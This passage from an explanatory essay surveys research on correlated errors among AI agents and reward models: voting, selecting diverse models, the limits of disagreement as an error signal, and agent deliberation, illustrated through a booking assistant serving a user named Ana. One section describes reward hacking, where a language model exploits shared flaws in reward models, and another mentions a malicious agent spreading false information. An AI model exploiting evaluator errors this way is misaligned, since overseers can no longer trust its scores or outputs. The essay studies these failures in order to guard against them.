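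Voting does worst when the models differ in quality. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On hard questions, the majority was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When Chen matched the models for quality, three different models beat three answers from the single best model by 2.7 points on average. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model.

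Voting can also succeed when most agents are wrong, if they are wrong in different ways. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* points out that if 40% of agents give the right answer and the wrong answers are scattered, the right answer still gets the most votes.

If errors are correlated, the most accurate agents don't necessarily make the best group. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that one should take the most accurate models when errors are independent. When errors are correlated, they add models one at a time, choosing whichever adds the most information to those already selected. On two question-answering tests and a set of film reviews, this did better than taking the most accurate models. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes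 from 28 models to show that shared errors can also change how many votes a system should require when wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it.

Bugaud tried to reduce the influence of near-duplicate models by holding a vote within each model family and then a vote among the families. On one test, the ordinary vote was wrong on 2.5% of questions that the best model got right. The two-stage vote got about a quarter of these right. But it lost 1.5 points on the much larger group of easy questions, because it gave weak families as much weight as large, strong ones.

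### Choosing agents that differ

Using models from different developers may not prevent shared errors. Among the models that Manrique and colleagues tested, similar ability mattered more than a shared developer for how alike two models' answers were. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to those of Gemini 3.1 Pro than to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) proposes a more direct measure of difference. Tieman and Markou collected replies to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and used file compression to compare them. If two replies compress much better together than separately, they share structure. They then subtracted the similarity that remained after shuffling the characters, which reflects only length and the mix of characters. Models that differed more on this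 measure gave the same wrong answers somewhat less often on ten unrelated benchmarks.

They then used the measure to select panels of five without looking at the right answers. Under majority vote, the selected panels gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 and 71.6 for equally capable panels. The benefit is real but small, perhaps because today's models are so alike that there is little variety to select from. Selecting for replies with different meanings removed fewer wrong answers.

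The gain is also limited because lower correlation removes only some shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept a false claim, if they accept false claims at rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>:

$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. In experiments with 15 open-weight models, whose verdicts were read from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation by about as much as in this example. Shared errors fell from 9.8%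 to 8.9% with one method of reading the verdicts and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. More accurate agents would help Ana more than agents from different model families.

### What disagreement can't reveal

A system can easily measure how much its agents disagree, and it is tempting to treat the result as a measure of how wrong they might be. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show what this misses. Suppose each agent's score for a flight is the sum of the flight's true score, an error c that all the agents share and an individual error u. If the individual errors are independent, the variance of the average score's error is

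$$\operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{n}$$

Averaging shrinks the second term and leaves the first untouched. The agents' expected disagreement, measured by their mean squared distance from the average, is

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

An error that all the agents share doesn't affect the differences between their scores, because it moves every score by the same amount. The agents can therefore agree closely even when their shared error is large. When they disagree strongly, the cause may be individual errors that mostly cancel when the scores are combined.

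Suppose three agents score a night flight 8, 9 and 10. Their errors are −1, 0 and 1 if the true score is 9, but 4, 5 and 6 if it is 4. The system receives the same scores in both cases, so it can't calculate from them which case it is in. Afrin and Shihab prove that this problem arises for any set of scores, because we can change the true scores and adjust every agent's error to match. Identifying the shared error therefore requires outside evidence or a further assumption.

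Researchers first found this problem in reward models, which learn from people's comparisons of answers to predict which answers people will prefer. A language model trained to produce answers that score highly may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. Using several reward models seemed like a natural way to guard against this.

Afrin and Shihab describe the early results as mixed. In 2022, Gleave and Irving used disagreement among reward models to decide which comparisons people should label next. This worked no better than choosing at random, and disagreement was only weakly related to error. In 2023, Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models often reduce reward hacking, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that some flaws survive because every member shares them. Ensembles worked better when their members already differed before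 learning from the comparisons than when they differed only in that final stage of training.

Later methods still rely on disagreement. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models identically on the same data and found that they gave the same answer quite different scores. They then penalised a language model for moving towards answers the reward models disagreed about. In a simulated choice among three options, this cut the chance of ending up with a worse policy than the initial one from 39% to 0.15%. The simulation assumes, though, that each estimate is right on average and that errors are independent across estimates. The method protects against individual models' errors, but it would not penalise an answer that all ten models overrate.

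### Why searching harder makes it worse

A shared error does more damage when the system searches many options for the one with the highest score. The chosen option tends to be good, overrated by the agents, or both. With more options, the largest overestimate is larger.

Suppose true scores and shared errors each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and there are so many agents that their individual errors have averaged out. The table shows the average result when the system picks the flight with the highest score.

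| Flights searched | Score of the chosen flight | Its true score | Best true score available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The chosen flight gets better as the number of flights grows, but half of its apparent advantage is always error. Between 10 and 1,000 flights, how much the agents overrate it more than doubles, and so does how far it falls short of the best available flight. Afrin and Shihab prove that, for thin-tailed errors like these, the expected overrating grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of options.

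When the errors are rare and large, searching more options can lead to a worse choice. Suppose one itinerary in 200 requires a change of airport, and every agent overlooks the change and so rates that itinerary above any sound one. The agents then agree on every choice, but a system that searches 10 itineraries picks a flawed one about 5% of the time, compared with 39% for a system that searches 100 and 99% for one that searches 1,000.

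Averaging is still worth doing. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems and used up to five reward models to pick the best. Using all five instead of one raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points and reduced how much the reward models overrated the picks. No more complex weighting clearly beat the plain average. The five models still picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. In another test, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

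### Evidence from Ana

These experiments used questions with agreed answers, so they don't measure how often agents share errors about one person's values. But agents that learned from similar data could easily make the same mistake about Ana. Van Steenkiste and Linzen reported that untrained language models tend to assume that people want the cheapest option. Suppose Ana prefers fast flights but always books cheap ones because her employer caps her fares. Ten such agents see her bookings, and each gives hypothesis A a probability of 0.9. A linear or logarithmic pool then gives A 0.9, a multiplicative pool gives it almost 1, and the ten reports contain no sign of the error.

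Evidence from Ana that doesn't depend on the same assumption can expose the error. More bookings under the employer's cap would only confirm the agents' view. It would help to ask her whether she chose those fares freely, or to offer her a choice on a trip without the cap. A large shared error should then show up quickly. If the agents are all right that she has a 0.9 chance of accepting a cheap flight each time, she should refuse three in a row only once in a thousand times.

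Rarer errors take longer to find. If the agents are unanimously wrong about 5% of decisions, the system must check about 45 random decisions with Ana to have a 90% chance of catching even one mistake. The checks must include decisions on which the agents agree, because a system that asks her only when they disagree will never find these mistakes.

Ana's answers can be mistaken too. If she presses the wrong button, all the agents appear to have made the same error. Afrin and Shihab show that two separate signals of quality can distinguish her mistakes from the agents' shared errors, provided that the signals' errors are unrelated to each other and to the agents' errors. For Ana, the signals might be her rating of a trip and whether she books the same kind of trip again. A mistake in one signal then has no systematic effect on the other, and the error that remains common to both is the agents'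 shared error. But in Afrin and Shihab's test, 80 pairs of answers gave a bound too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise bound would take about 100,000 pairs. No single person could supply that many, so a system would have to estimate the typical size of shared errors from other users.

Logic can reveal some shared errors without input from Ana. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, exactly one of which is true. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. For example, two agents might both say that Ana would take a night flight and, in answer to a separate question, that she would refuse it. This doesn't contradict Afrin and Shihab's result, because the test adds the assumption that exactly one of the claims is true. The test misses shared errors when the agents accept the false claim and reject the true one. After correcting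 for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that it caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. It caught fewer when they read the verdicts from the models' internal activity with a method trained on both claims, since that training encourages consistency.

### Discussion before pooling

Agents with different information could share it before they report their estimates. If one has read Ana's calendar and another has read her emails, an exchange could leave both better informed, depending on which facts they share and retain.

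Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tested groups of agents on 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 questions about the news. All the agents in a group ran on the same language model. The researchers split each case into short facts, gave each agent some of them and an initial position for or against, and let the agents talk for three rounds. The agents' positions converged, but by the end the groups had stopped mentioning many of the relevant facts. With GPT-4.1, groups dropped up to 72% of these facts on the news questions when each agent heard from only some of the others. With Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5, the loss was between about 22% and 38%.

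These figures overstate the loss for a system that keeps the whole conversation, because a fact that no agent mentions in the last round may still be in the agents' records. A system that reads only the final statements would lose every such fact. Wan and colleagues also found that the groups' final positions stayed close to those the underlying model already tended to produce. This kind of discussion replaces the agents' initial disagreement with the shared error of the model they run on. A single malicious agent could also introduce false information, which the others then repeated.

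In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) studied discussions about values more directly, using 1,980 runs of five agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. Flechtner measured success by whether agents who shared reasons also came to share preferences, which doesn't require them to agree. Discussion strengthened this link only slightly, and mostly on practical questions rather than ethically contested ones. The agents began with about a third of the variety of views among human participants.

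Flechtner's agents moved further apart as they talked, unlike the agents in Wan and colleagues' experiment and unlike people in assemblies, who usually move closer together. The two experiments may have differed because Wan and colleagues assigned their agents opposing positions, which the agents could abandon for the model's usual view, while Flechtner's agents started out alike. The change in agreement was not a good sign of how much the agents had learned from each other in either experiment.

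Ana's system can benefit from discussion without relying on the final consensus. It should record each agent's probabilities and evidence before the agents talk. The agents should then exchange facts and sources instead of conclusions, much as in InfoDelphi. Agent 2 should change its estimate if it learns from the calendar that Ana has a meeting at nine. If it learns only that agent 1 is confident, the two estimates will move closer together even though neither agent knows anything more about Ana.
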